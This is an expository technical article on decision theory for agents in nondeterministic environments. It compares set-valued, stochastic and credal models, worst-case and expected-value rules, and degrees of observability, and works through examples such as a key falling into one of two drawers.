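# Nondeterministic environments in the theory of rational agents, and what follows when outcomes are observed

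## Agents, environments and what makes an agent optimal

In decision theory, control theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions one after another based on what it perceives, and its environment is whatever those actions affect. The notion is deliberately broad, and Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, meant his version to cover robots, computer programs and thermostats. Researchers try to find the best way of choosing actions, which depends on how the environment reacts. In a deterministic environment, an action taken in a given situation has exactly one result, whereas in a nondeterministic environment it can have several, and the agent cannot control which one occurs.

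Nondeterminism also raises the question of whether the agent observes the result of an action before it acts again. Much of the theory assumes that it does. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* lists this as a common simplifying assumption that keeps the reasoning tractable, and describes uncertainty about the present state as probably the largest source of complexity in an agent's reasoning.

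### States, percepts and actions

A convenient description of the whole arrangement comes from two computer scientists, Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. At every step the environment is in some state, which belongs to a set X. The agent does not necessarily have access to the state. What it receives is a percept, and a function fₚ, the perceptual filter, determines which percept goes with which state. The agent then performs an action, and a second function fₑ, the transition function, takes the action and the present state and returns the next state. From an initial state X₀ the interaction unrolls by three rules:

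- O(t) = fₚ(X(t)): the percept at step t depends on the state at step t.
- A(t) = f(O(0), …, O(t)): the action depends on all percepts so far.
- X(t+1) = fₑ(A(t), X(t)): the next state depends on the action and the present state.

The f in the middle line is the mathematical description of the agent. To explain the filter, Goodwin imagines a person inside the agent at a control panel, with buttons that send commands and lights that show the sensor readings. The person can observe the world only through the lights. If every state of the world produces a different pattern of lights, the person always knows which state the world is in. If two states produce the same pattern, the person cannot tell them apart from the current lights alone, though remembering earlier patterns may help.

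In this form the environment is deterministic, because fₑ returns a single state. Russell and Subramanian remark that they could extend the definitions to nondeterministic environments, though this would complicate the exposition, and that none of their results depends in a significant way on determinism. That is reasonable for their purpose of studying agents with limited computing time, but the extension changes the role of perception a great deal. If an agent knows fₑ and the initial state of a deterministic environment, it can calculate every later state from its own actions. It learns nothing new from its percepts, and some fixed list of actions that ignores them does as well as any other way of choosing actions. When fₑ allows several next states, the agent can't determine the state by calculation alone. It has to learn the state from its percepts, if it can learn it at all, so what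 the filter lets through begins to matter.

Goodwin considers the Newtonian view, on which the world is deterministic and any apparent nondeterminism comes from limited information about its state and limited ability to compute the consequences. He still keeps nondeterminism in his model because the environment may contain other agents with free will. *Agent Design Space* gives a formal counterpart of the Newtonian view, in which a system with random effects can be rewritten as a deterministic one where the effect of an action depends on features that the agent does not observe. The choice between the two descriptions matters little for an agent that is about to act, because under either one it does not know what its action will bring. Neither description determines what the agent will know one step later.

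### Runs and policies

A run, which many authors call a history, is the record of an interaction so far: a state, an action, the next state, the next action, and so on. In *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003) give a definition that allows for nondeterminism. Their environment has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a function τ that maps a run and a new action to the set of states that may follow. A run is possible for a given agent if every action in it is the one the agent picks at that point and every state in it belongs to the set that τ allows there. An agent has only one possible run in a deterministic environment but may have very many in this one, so judging the agent requires judging all of them.

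Because τ takes the whole run as input and not only the latest state, the effect of an action in a given state can depend on how the agent got there. Laurence and colleagues draw a small example in which the agent is never allowed to perform the same action twice.

A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every finite run the agent could have seen. Since the rule may use the entire run, the agent has perfect recall of what it has observed and done. A policy may also randomise, giving a probability distribution over actions. Russell and Subramanian could leave the agent's own actions out of its input, because an agent that follows a fixed rule can work out from its percepts what it must have done. An agent that randomises cannot always work this out, which is one reason to keep the actions in the input.

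Authors differ over what a run should contain. Laurence and colleagues put the environment's states into it, so their agents always see what happened. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, drops states altogether and works with actions and percepts only. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) follows the same convention. There a policy π takes a history and returns a distribution over actions, while an environment ν takes a history and an action and returns a distribution over percepts. The probability of a given run is then a product with two factors per step:

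P(run) = ∏ π(action | history) · ν(percept | history, action)

Policy and environment have almost the same form in this equation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The symmetry breaks because somebody wants the agent to do well.

A model without states is no less general, because we can treat each history as a state. The scheme with a filter is preferable here because it can represent something unseen, such as a key in a drawer, while a model that contains only percepts cannot.

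### Utility, value and the best bound

A utility function U assigns a number to each complete run. Russell and Subramanian regard it as external to both the agent and the environment. It defines the problem the agent's designer has to solve, and the agent need not represent U itself. The simplest utility has two values, one for success and one for failure. In the achievement tasks of Laurence and colleagues, a run succeeds if it passes through a goal state, and an agent solves the task only if all its possible runs succeed. Goodwin also starts from success and failure, then refines this into a utility over the ways of completing the task, and finally weights the cases by their likelihood to get an expected performance.

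The value of a policy is the number by which one compares it with other policies. In a deterministic environment the value is simply the utility of the one run that the policy produces. A nondeterministic environment produces many runs, so one needs a rule that turns many utilities into a single figure. Where probabilities are available the usual rule is the expectation:

V(π) = Σ P(run | π) · U(run)

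Where they are not, something else has to do this work, for instance the worst case.

In much of the literature, utility is a sum of rewards, which are numbers the agent receives step by step. With a finite horizon, utility includes only the rewards up to some fixed step. With an infinite horizon, the interaction never ends. Discounting multiplies each reward by a weight, usually smaller the later the reward comes, so that an endless stream of rewards still adds up to a finite number. The most common weight is γᵗ at step t, for some γ between 0 and 1.

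An optimal policy is one that has the largest value. Russell and Subramanian write this as f_opt = argmax V(f), where f is an agent function, and Hutter also uses an argmax. This makes sense only if a largest value exists. One does exist in Hutter's basic setting, because with a fixed lifespan and finitely many actions and percepts there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare.

With infinitely many policies, the list of values may have no largest member, but if the values are bounded it has a supremum, the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. The optimal value is this supremum, whether or not any policy reaches it. An environment from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates both cases. At each step the agent can go right, which gives no reward, or go up, which gives a one-time reward of (t+1)/(t+2) after t steps to the right. The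 reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the agent waits. With a discount factor γ, the policy of waiting t steps has the value γᵗ(t+1)/(t+2). For γ = 0.9 the first four values are 0.5, 0.6, about 0.61 and about 0.58, so the best policy is to go up after two steps. Without discounting, the supremum is 1 but there is no maximum, because going up one step later always gives a larger reward and never going up gives 0.

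This environment is deterministic, so chance does not cause the gap. Lattimore and Hutter built it to show a different fault, in an agent whose moving horizon covers only the present step and the next. At each step the agent plans to go up at the next one, but when it gets there, moving right once more looks better still, so it never collects anything.

An optimal policy can fail to exist even when rewards are discounted. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) contains a discounted model in which the agent faces one real choice, among infinitely many actions. Each action yields strictly less in expectation than a certain bound, and no optimal policy exists. Whether the supremum is attained can also depend on which policies are allowed. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) repeats an example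 from Puterman's 1994 textbook in which a policy's value is its average reward per step. A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state earns either 0 or 1 − 1/i for some whole number i, so it never reaches the supremum of 1. A policy that also uses the history can earn 1.

When no policy attains the supremum, one can look for a policy that comes close. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) gives the standard definition for the case where value is the probability of success. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is at most ε below the supremum, and it is optimal if this holds for ε = 0.

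Near-optimality is a weaker guarantee than it may seem in a nondeterministic environment. The 2016 thesis points out that a policy that attains the optimal value from the start also takes optimal actions after every history it can reach, but a policy that is ε-optimal at the start need not be ε-optimal later. Such a policy can act badly after an unlikely outcome because this barely lowers its expected utility at the start. Suppose that utilities range from 0 to 1 and that a policy acts as badly as possible after an outcome with probability 0.001. This lowers its expected utility at the start by at most 0.001, but once the outcome has occurred, the loss may be as large as 1.

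The discussion so far treats the policy as a mathematical function. Russell and Subramanian argued that this kind of optimality is often the wrong target for a designer, because no program on a real machine can compute the best action before the next percept arrives. A chess program that searched the game to its end would find the right move, but long after its clock had run out. They therefore looked for the best program that a given machine can run. The best policy is still useful for measuring how far such programs fall short, and one can study it without asking whether any machine could compute it.

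### A key in one of two drawers

A small example has all the parts. A cabinet has a left and a right drawer, and a key is loose somewhere inside the frame. The agent shakes the cabinet, and the key falls into one of the drawers. The agent then does one of three things, and the run ends:

| Action after the shake | Key in the left drawer | Key in the right drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 1 | 0 |
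| Open the right drawer | 0 | 1 |
| Decline to choose | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The entries are utilities. The shake is the nondeterministic step, where one action has two possible next states. The rules don't specify how likely the key is to end up in each drawer, or even whether it makes sense to speak of a likelihood. They also don't specify the filter fₚ, so the example has two versions. In one, the drawers have glass fronts, so the two states produce different percepts. In the other, the fronts are wood, so the agent hears the same rattle in both states.

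With glass fronts, the agent can choose its action according to where the key is. It has three options for the percept "left" and three for the percept "right", which makes nine deterministic policies for what it does after the shake. With wooden fronts there is only one percept, so the agent must do the same thing wherever the key is, and only three deterministic policies remain. These three are also available with glass fronts, where the agent would follow them by ignoring what it sees. Wooden fronts rule out the other six, which depend on where the key is and include the obvious policy of opening the drawer that contains it.

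If the cabinet had a tilt that always sent the key to the left, and the agent knew it, it would not matter whether the key was behind wood or glass. It matters only because the key could land in more than one place. An agent that cannot see the key needs a belief about how keys fall to judge whether a guess is worth more than the 0.6 it could get for certain, while an agent that can see the key needs no such belief.

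## Sets, probabilities and sets of probabilities: the ways to model an open outcome

The rules of the cabinet do not specify how the key falls, and there are three common ways to model it. A modeller can simply list the drawers where the key might land, give each drawer a probability, or give a range of probabilities, for instance that the key lands on the left with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The choice of model matters only when the drawers have wooden fronts, where it can change which action is best.

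### Three kinds of environment

A set-valued environment assigns to each run and action a set of states that may come next. The function τ that Laurence and colleagues use has this type:

τ : runs × actions → sets of states

The set can be empty. The agent then cannot perform that action at that point, and the run ends when no action is available. Because the model contains no information about which outcome is more likely, one usually judges a policy by its worst case:

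V(π) = min U(run), over all runs that are possible under π

With infinitely many runs there may be no minimum, so the infimum (the largest number that no run's utility falls below) takes its place. If utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy has value 1 exactly when it succeeds on every possible run, as in the achievement tasks of Laurence and colleagues. They set the same standard for maintenance tasks, in which the agent must avoid certain states. In the cabinet with wooden fronts, opening either drawer has a worst case of 0, so the best action is to decline and take 0.6.

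A stochastic environment assigns a single probability distribution instead of a set:

μ : runs × actions → probability distributions over states

Here the value of a policy is its expected utility. LaValle (2020), in the textbook section *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, justifies this rule for a robot that has gathered statistics on its surroundings and expects the same frequencies to continue, because the rule then minimises average cost over many independent trials. If the key lands on the left with probability 0.7, opening the left drawer is worth 0.7 and beats declining. In general, guessing beats declining if one of the drawers has a probability above 0.6 of holding the key.

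A credal environment assigns a set of distributions, which many authors call a credal set:

κ : runs × actions → sets of probability distributions over states

At each step some distribution from the set determines the next state, but the agent doesn't know which one. The usual value of a policy is its lowest expected utility over all such choices of distributions. If the probability of "left" lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the lowest expected utility is 0.5 for opening the left drawer and 0.2 for opening the right one, so the agent declines. If the range is 0.65 to 0.8, opening the left drawer has an expected utility of at least 0.65 and becomes the best action.

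The Alignment Forum post *crisp supra decision processes* models a population of Sumatran tigers. Each year a conservation group, which knows whether the population still exists, either manages it or does nothing. With management, the yearly probability of extinction is 0.06. Without it, the probability depends on how well the tigers' core subpopulations are connected, which is hard to estimate. The group's best estimates of the probability are 0.2 for 25% connectivity and 0.08 for 50%, so the model includes every probability between 0.08 and 0.2.

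Connectivity also changes over time, which affects the calculation. If an unmanaged population has the same unknown probability p of dying out in each year, the probability that it survives the first year and dies out in the second is (1 − p)p, which lies between 0.0736 and 0.16. If the probability can differ between the two years, the range widens to between 0.064 and 0.184. The post allows such changes, and so does *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty* (2022), where the set of transition probabilities stays constant but the actual probabilities may vary. Whether an agent will later want to follow its original plan can depend on whether the probabilities are assumed to be fixed or allowed to vary.

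The lowest expectation is also only one of several possible rules. De Cooman and Troffaes call it maximinity in *Dynamic Programming for Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain* and compare it with two other criteria, maximality and robust optimality. All three are equivalent when there is only one distribution. Maximality, in its usual form, rejects a policy only if some other policy has a higher expectation under every distribution in the set. If the probability that a key is in the left drawer lies between 0.5 and 0.8, maximality rejects opening the right drawer but allows both opening the left drawer and declining, because each is better than the other for some probabilities in that range. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* instead treats the unknown transition probabilities as random variables. It evaluates a policy with a risk measure, a function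 that turns an uncertain return into one number and may give extra weight to bad results.

### One table, two best actions

The worst-case rule and the expectation rule can disagree even when applied to the same table of costs. LaValle represents everything a robot can't control as an imaginary second player called nature. In an example from LaValle's section on games against nature, the robot has three actions, u₁ to u₃, and nature has three, θ₁ to θ₃. The middle columns of the table contain costs, so lower is better. The last column is calculated with the probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 for nature's actions.

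| Robot's action | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | Highest cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| u₃ | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4/5 |

Worst-case reasoning selects u₁, whose cost is never above 1, while minimizing expected cost selects u₂, because its two negative entries together have a probability of 4/5. The second choice depends on the probabilities. If they are 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, u₁ has the lowest expected cost, as LaValle also notes. Its expected cost is −0.7, against 1.3 for u₂. u₃ can never beat u₁, because the cost of u₁ is no higher in any column.

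A credal model can recommend either action. Suppose the robot considers every mixture that gives weight 1 − t to the distribution in the table and weight t to the alternative one, for t between 0 and some limit T. The expected cost of u₁ is then −0.7t, which is at most 0, and the expected cost of u₂ is −1 + 2.3t, which is at most −1 + 2.3T. The robot should choose u₂ if T is below about 0.43 and u₁ if T is larger. As the set of distributions grows, the robot's choice comes closer to that of worst-case reasoning.

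Treating nature's three actions as equally likely is a substantive assumption, even when the robot knows nothing about nature, and LaValle warns that conclusions drawn from it are dangerous. Under this assumption, u₂ in the table has an expected cost of −1/3 and u₁ an expected cost of 0, so the robot chooses u₂. If the designer represents the same ignorance by a set without probabilities, the robot chooses u₁.

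The worst case also depends on whether nature knows the robot's action when it chooses. If it doesn't, the robot gains by randomising. Choosing u₁ with probability 3/5 and u₂ with probability 2/5 gives expected costs of 1/5, 1/5 and −4/5 in the three columns, so the worst expected cost falls from 1 to 1/5. If nature chooses after the robot has acted, randomising doesn't help, because nature can respond to whichever action was selected. The function τ fits this second case, since the set it returns depends on the action.

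The two rules extend to whole plans. LaValle's *Sequential Decision Theory* describes set-valued planning as the search for a plan guaranteed to work whatever nature does, and probabilistic planning as the search for a plan with the best average result over many executions.

### Which model contains which

A modeller can turn any set-valued environment into a credal one by replacing each set of states with the set of all probability distributions over those states. For a deterministic policy, the lowest expectation then equals the worst case, because some of the distributions give probability 1 to the worst outcome and none can produce a lower expectation. A stochastic environment is a credal one in which every set contains a single distribution. A deterministic environment is a special case of all three.

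*Planning under Risk and Knightian Uncertainty*, by Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros, describes probabilistic and set-valued planning as the two extremes of a continuum, with problems that combine the two in between. "Risk" here means uncertainty with known probabilities, and "Knightian uncertainty" means uncertainty without them. *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, by Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), likewise presents a framework that generalises both expected-value control and minimax control, the control theorist's name for worst-case reasoning.

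One can also turn a stochastic environment into a set-valued one by keeping only the outcomes with positive probability and discarding how likely they are. In an example from LaValle's *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, a friend offers a choice between 1 euro in cash and a cheque for 1,000 euros that has a small chance of bouncing. An agent that considers only the worst case takes the cash, however rich and reliable the friend is.

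This choice is partly due to the rule. LaValle also describes regret, the cost one could have saved by acting differently, given what nature did. The largest possible regret is 1 euro with the cheque and 999 euros with the cash, so an agent that minimises its worst regret takes the cheque. But it would also take the cheque from a friend who is nearly always broke, because neither rule can use information that the model no longer contains.

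Using sets instead of probabilities can lose more information over many steps. LaValle's *Model Definition* puts a robot on the number line at position 100 and asks it to reach −1, 0 or 1. At each step the robot tries to move one unit left or right, and nature adds a disturbance of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. No plan guarantees success, because nature can push the robot the wrong way every time. But if the five disturbances are equally likely, always trying to move left succeeds with probability 1. The robot drifts left by one unit per step on average, and it can't jump over the three goal positions because it never moves more than three units at once. Suppose instead that the disturbance 2 has probability 0.8 and the others 0.05 each. The robot then drifts right even when it tries to move left, and it almost never reaches the goal. The sets of possible outcomes are the same in both cases, so the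 set-valued model cannot distinguish them.

The probabilities become irrelevant if the task has a fixed number of steps, each step has finitely many outcomes, and the designer requires success to be certain. A policy then succeeds with probability 1 exactly when it succeeds on every possible run. This guarantee still depends on which outcomes the sets include. LaValle's example is a sonar that measures the distance to a wall but occasionally misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. Including such errors in the model may make the sensor useless under worst-case reasoning, while leaving them out makes the guarantee false whenever they occur.

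LaValle points out that expected-value reasoning can imitate worst-case reasoning. If the probabilities may depend on the agent's action, one can give nearly all the probability to the worst outcome of each action. A cheque that bounces with probability 0.999999 is worth a tenth of a cent on average, so the agent takes the cash. LaValle considers this possible for virtually any worst-case problem, but asks what could justify such probabilities. They also depend on the utilities, so if the designer changes which outcome counts as worst, the probabilities have to change even though the environment has not. The credal model represents the environment independently of the utilities.

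### The word "nondeterministic"

Authors use "nondeterministic" in several senses. The broad sense used so far covers all three kinds of environment. LaValle uses the word only for the set-valued kind, in contrast to "probabilistic", and takes both terms from the roboticist Erdmann. LaValle calls "possibilistic" an excellent alternative but considers it too similar to "probabilistic" in English, a problem that "set-valued" avoids.

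In a third sense, nondeterminism is the agent's choice between actions, which stays open until somebody fixes a policy. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (2020) uses the word this way when it describes a policy as resolving all nondeterminism and leaving a purely stochastic process. This sense doesn't include the randomness of the environment. The related word "multivalued" can also mislead, because it often refers to sets of states, but *crisp supra decision processes* applies it to sets of distributions.

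### Dynamics that depend on the past

All three types take whole runs as input and so allow history-dependent dynamics. In a state-dependent (Markov) environment, only the latest state and the action matter, so the input can be written as "states × actions" instead of "runs × actions". An MDP is a state-dependent stochastic environment.

Laurence and colleagues describe a history-dependent environment with six states, in which the agent may not repeat an action. The action α₂ leads from state e₂ to state e₃ if the agent has not used it before. But if the agent reached e₂ by performing α₀ and then α₂, it cannot perform α₂ again, and τ returns the empty set. Knowing that the agent is in e₂ is therefore not enough to determine what α₂ does.

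A modeller can make this environment state-dependent by adding to each state a record of the actions already used. With four actions there are 2⁴ = 16 possible records, so the six states become at most 96. An agent with perfect recall can reconstruct the record from its run, but a memoryless policy that depends only on the original six states can't. When such a policy returns to a state, it picks the same action as before, which is no longer available, so it can never get past the same state twice.

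In a credal environment, the sets may depend only on the current state even if the actual dynamics depend on more than that. The range of extinction probabilities for unmanaged tigers is the same every year, but in *crisp supra decision processes* the choice of a distribution from the set can depend on the entire history. This year's probability might depend on what the conservation group did ten years ago, and the agent knows only that the probability lies within the range.

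### Drawing the noise before the first move

The fourth representation is a deterministic function with an extra input:

next state = g(state, action, θ)

The noise variable θ stands for everything that affects the outcome apart from the state and the action. On LaValle's number line, g adds the position, the attempted move and the disturbance. The same function can describe all three kinds of environment. The states that g returns for the different values of θ form the set of possible outcomes. If each value of θ has a probability, the probability of a next state is the sum of the probabilities of all the values that lead to it. Repeating this sum for every distribution in a set of distributions over θ gives a credal environment.

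In *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty*, Poole (1997) builds a modelling language on this separation. All the uncertainty is in independent choices, some made by agents and some by nature, and nature's choices have probabilities. A logic program with no uncertainty of its own then derives the consequences of these choices.

If the randomness enters only through θ, there is no need to wait for each step before drawing it. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, convert a stochastic environment into a deterministic one as follows:

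1. Write the transition as g(s, a, p), where p is a random number between 0 and 1. If a shake sends the key to the left with probability 0.7, g returns "left" when p is at most 0.7 and "right" otherwise.
2. Before the first move, draw an endless list of independent random numbers p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Make the list part of the state, which becomes (s, p₁, p₂, p₃, …).
3. Let the action a lead from this state to (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …). Each move uses up one number, and no further randomness enters.
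4. Let the agent's policy and the rewards depend only on s, as they did before.

Ng and Jordan note that a suitable g exists for every transition distribution. The visible part of the state follows the same probabilities as in the original environment, so every policy keeps its value and the best attainable bound stays the same. This also holds for policies that use the whole run so far, because when the agent chooses an action, the next number on the list is independent of that run, just as a fresh draw would be.

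A set-valued environment can be treated similarly, without probabilities, by fixing in advance one permitted response for every run and action. A deterministic policy then produces exactly one run for each such choice of responses, and the runs produced across all choices are the same ones that were possible before.

The conversion is useful for computing good policies. Ng and Jordan draw a limited number of lists, which they call scenarios, and test every candidate policy on the same ones. They then estimate a policy's value by averaging over deterministic runs, so they can search for a good policy by maximising an ordinary function.

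The environment is now deterministic, but nothing changes for the agent. It can't calculate later states, because the initial state includes a list that it cannot see, so it still has to learn the result of each action from its percepts. Formally, an MDP has become a POMDP, because the agent now observes only part of the state. A fully observed environment with random outcomes can thus be the same problem for the agent as a partly observed one with deterministic outcomes, and planning methods for hidden states apply to both.

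An agent that could read the list would face an easier problem. In LaValle's table, a robot that acts without knowing nature's choice can achieve an expected cost of −1 at best. If it could see nature's choice first, it would pick the action with the lowest cost in each column, which would reduce its expected cost to −1.6. Observing an outcome after acting gives no such advantage, because the robot can use that knowledge only for its next action.

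How much an agent would gain from reading the list can depend on the choice of g, since different functions can give the same transition probabilities. Suppose two actions each succeed with probability 1/2. One version of g makes both succeed when p is at most 1/2. Another makes the first succeed when p is at most 1/2 and the second when p is above it. An agent that can't see p succeeds half the time under either version. If it can see p, it still succeeds half the time under the first version but always succeeds under the second. The two versions also differ on whether an agent that failed would have succeeded with the other action, and no record of states and actions can show which version is correct.

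## What it means for an outcome to be observed

In the cabinet with glass fronts, the agent sees where the key has fallen before it has to choose a drawer. To state the same condition for any environment, collect all the percepts and actions up to step t in one record:

I(t) = (O(0), A(0), O(1), A(1), …, A(t−1), O(t))

The agent observes outcomes if some function h recovers the current state from this record, at every step of every possible run:

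X(t) = h(I(t))

The record at step t contains all the earlier records, so an agent with perfect recall can apply h to each of them and reconstruct the whole run of states. Its policy may therefore depend on that run. The condition also covers the starting state. It requires certainty, so a sensor that is right 999 times out of 1,000 does not satisfy it.

An agent can observe an outcome by remembering earlier percepts, even if the latest one doesn't reveal the state. Suppose the drawer fronts are wood, but the key clicks when it falls into the left drawer and makes no sound when it falls into the right one. One step later, the cabinet looks and sounds the same either way. An agent that remembers whether it heard a click still knows where the key is, although a memoryless policy could not use this information.

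Many definitions of an agent assume this condition without stating it. Laurence and colleagues define an agent as a function from runs to actions, where runs consist of environment states, so their definition excludes agents with imperfect perception. Their reactive agents follow memoryless policies, ignoring the past but still seeing the present state perfectly. Only their oblivious agents, whose actions depend only on the number of steps so far, cannot see the state.

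Novák and Jamroga state this assumption more openly in *Agents, Actions and Goals in Dynamic Environments*. They model environments as MDPs and note that this implicitly assumes that agents can always recognise the current state exactly. Even so, the assumption is easy to forget. The same paper lists imprecise sensors among the reasons a robot's actions may fail, but a robot with such sensors cannot always recognise its state.

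### From full observation to none

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an agent's senses by a probability Pr(o | s, a, s′). This is the chance of receiving the observation o when action a has led from state s to state s′. The observation arrives before the agent chooses its next action. Their running example is an office robot that fetches coffee and mail, and they distinguish three cases:

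- In a fully observable process, the observation is the new state itself. The robot always knows whether mail is waiting, even if it was elsewhere when the mail arrived.
- In a non-observable process, the observation is the same whatever happens. The robot can only carry out a fixed sequence of actions.
- In a partially observable process, the observation may be incomplete or wrong. The robot might know its own location exactly but have to visit the mailroom to find out about the mail.

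In the mailroom, the robot can check for mail. Its sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 if there is some and 0.05 if there is none. Outside the mailroom, the sensor always reports no mail. How much the robot observes therefore depends partly on its own actions, and it may have to spend time looking.

Boutilier and colleagues also distinguish the sequence of states and actions, which is used to judge the agent, from the sequence of observations and actions, on which the agent must base its policy. The two are equivalent only under full observability.

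We can use the cabinet example to compare the value of different degrees of observation. Suppose the key falls into the left drawer with probability 0.7. In an additional version of the example, a signal indicates the correct drawer nine times out of ten.

| What the agent observes | Best expected utility | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The key | 1 | 1 |
| A signal that is right with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
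| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.6 |

An agent with the signal has nine deterministic policies, as many as it would have with glass fronts, but they depend on the signal rather than the key. Following the signal has an expected utility of 0.9. An agent that considers only the worst case gains nothing from the signal, because under any policy that ever opens a drawer, that drawer might be empty.

An agent has nothing to learn from observing if it knows the initial state and can predict everything that will happen. According to Boutilier and colleagues, traditional planning research in artificial intelligence often assumed both, and implicitly assumed that the agent observes nothing while it acts.

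### Conditions that resemble it

Observing an outcome is different from observing the noise behind it. If the next state is g(state, action, θ), an agent that sees the next state learns only that θ has one of the values that lead there. On LaValle's number line, the robot can identify the disturbance by subtracting its old position and its attempted move from its new position. In the office, the state records only whether the mailbox contains mail, so if more mail arrives in a box that already has some, even a robot that sees the entire state cannot tell that anything arrived. Conversely, an agent might read the random number that decides where the key falls, but if it doesn't know g, it still doesn't know which drawer to open.

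An observed outcome also doesn't reveal what another action would have done. Suppose the agent can shake the cabinet gently or hard. If it shakes gently and sees through the glass that the key is on the left, it still doesn't learn where a hard shake would have sent the key. An agent can also know what another action would have done without observing the outcome of its own. Suppose the cabinet has wooden fronts, and the agent can also tilt it in a way that always sends the key to the left. After a shake, the agent can't see where the key is, but it knows that the tilt would have sent it to the left.

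An agent can also see its reward without seeing the state. If it declines to choose in the wooden cabinet, it receives 0.6 wherever the key is and learns nothing about the key. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, describes a robot that sees the state but not its reward. The robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. It sees the balls and bins perfectly but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell whether it has sorted them correctly without doing an experiment.

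When the agent observes the outcome also matters. Suppose the wooden fronts slide open an hour after the agent has chosen. The agent ends up with a complete record of the run, but when it chose, it had only the three policies available to an agent that sees nothing. The late observation cannot improve that choice, but if the agent faces the same cabinet every day, it can count how often the key falls to the left and use the count in later choices.

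An agent may observe every outcome without knowing the environment's law, that is, which outcomes can follow an action and how likely they are. Behind glass, the agent sees the key even if it doesn't know how keys fall. Conversely, in blackjack, which Hutter gives as an example of a known environment, the player can calculate the probabilities but cannot see the dealer's face-down card.

### Describing an environment by its percepts alone

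In Hutter's framework, which leaves out states, the agent receives every percept. This suggests that the assumption of observed outcomes costs nothing, because one can convert any environment with hidden states into this form. In the stochastic case the conversion has three steps:

1. For each record of percepts and actions, calculate how probable each hidden state is.
2. Average over these states to get the probability of each possible next percept, ρ(percept | record, action).
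3. Discard the states and treat ρ as the environment.

Any policy that uses only percepts and actions produces the same runs of percepts and actions, with the same probabilities, as it did before.

In the wooden cabinet, the key ends up in the left drawer with probability 0.7. After the conversion, the shake has a single outcome, a rattle, and opening the left drawer produces the percept "key" with probability 0.7 and "empty" with probability 0.3. The chance event has moved from the shake to the opening of the drawer, and the agent observes the results of both. With glass fronts, the shake keeps its two outcomes and opening a drawer has only one. The best expected utility is still 0.7 with wood and 1 with glass, so the conversion changes which events count as outcomes without giving the agent new information.

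The conversion preserves the value of every policy if utility depends only on percepts and actions. Hutter's framework satisfies this condition by definition, because each percept includes a reward and a policy's value is the expected sum of these rewards. But suppose the agent hands one of the wooden drawers, unopened, to somebody who gains 1 if the key is inside, and the agent never learns whether it was. Two runs with the same percepts and actions can then have different utilities.

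The conversion can also make a Markov environment non-Markov. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that wants to get from an office to a printer. On leaving the office, it is likely to end up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different actions. The environment is Markov when the two places are separate states. If the agent treats them as one state, the next percept depends on more than the current percept and action, and a deterministic policy based only on the current percept takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer. Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how good each action is in each state, is then not guaranteed to converge.

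Making the whole record the state restores the Markov property, but the number of possible records grows quickly. With two percepts and two actions, there are 4¹⁰ possible continuations after ten steps, more than a million, and the agent never meets the same record twice. An agent that doesn't know the environment's law therefore has no repeated situations to learn from unless it assumes further structure. Hutter acknowledges this problem, remarking that a theory covering all environments without any assumptions leads at best to negative results.

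The claim is correct about what an agent can achieve with utilities it perceives. It is much less useful for results that need a small set of recurring states, and it leaves open how to handle utilities the agent cannot perceive.

### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

People often care about results they never see. In an example from Kosoy, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually can't see the result when it occurs, and may never see it.

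A modeller can try to keep the percept-only description by replacing each hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's record. When the left drawer is handed over unopened, this value is 0.7. Kosoy shows that the replacement preserves the expected utility of every policy. An agent that already has probabilities and wants only to maximise expected utility can therefore use the replacement without loss.

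But the replacement changes how one measures learning. The usual measure is Bayesian regret, the expected gap between the agent's utility and that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. In Kosoy's example, the initial state has reward 1/2, a good state has reward 1 and a bad state has reward 0. The agent has two actions, a₊ and a₋. Under one hypothesis, a₊ always leads to the good state and a₋ to the bad one, and under the other hypothesis the effects are swapped. The agent knows the reward of each state, and no mistake is permanent, because it can switch actions at the next step. But it can never find out which hypothesis is true, because it receives the same percept at every step under both hypotheses, whatever it does.

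If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per step, for a total of 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. A reference agent that knows the true hypothesis gets 1/2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. After the replacement, every reward is 1/2 and the reference agent also gets only 5, so the regret is 0. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the loss no longer appears in the regret because the two hypotheses are the same environment in the percept-only description.

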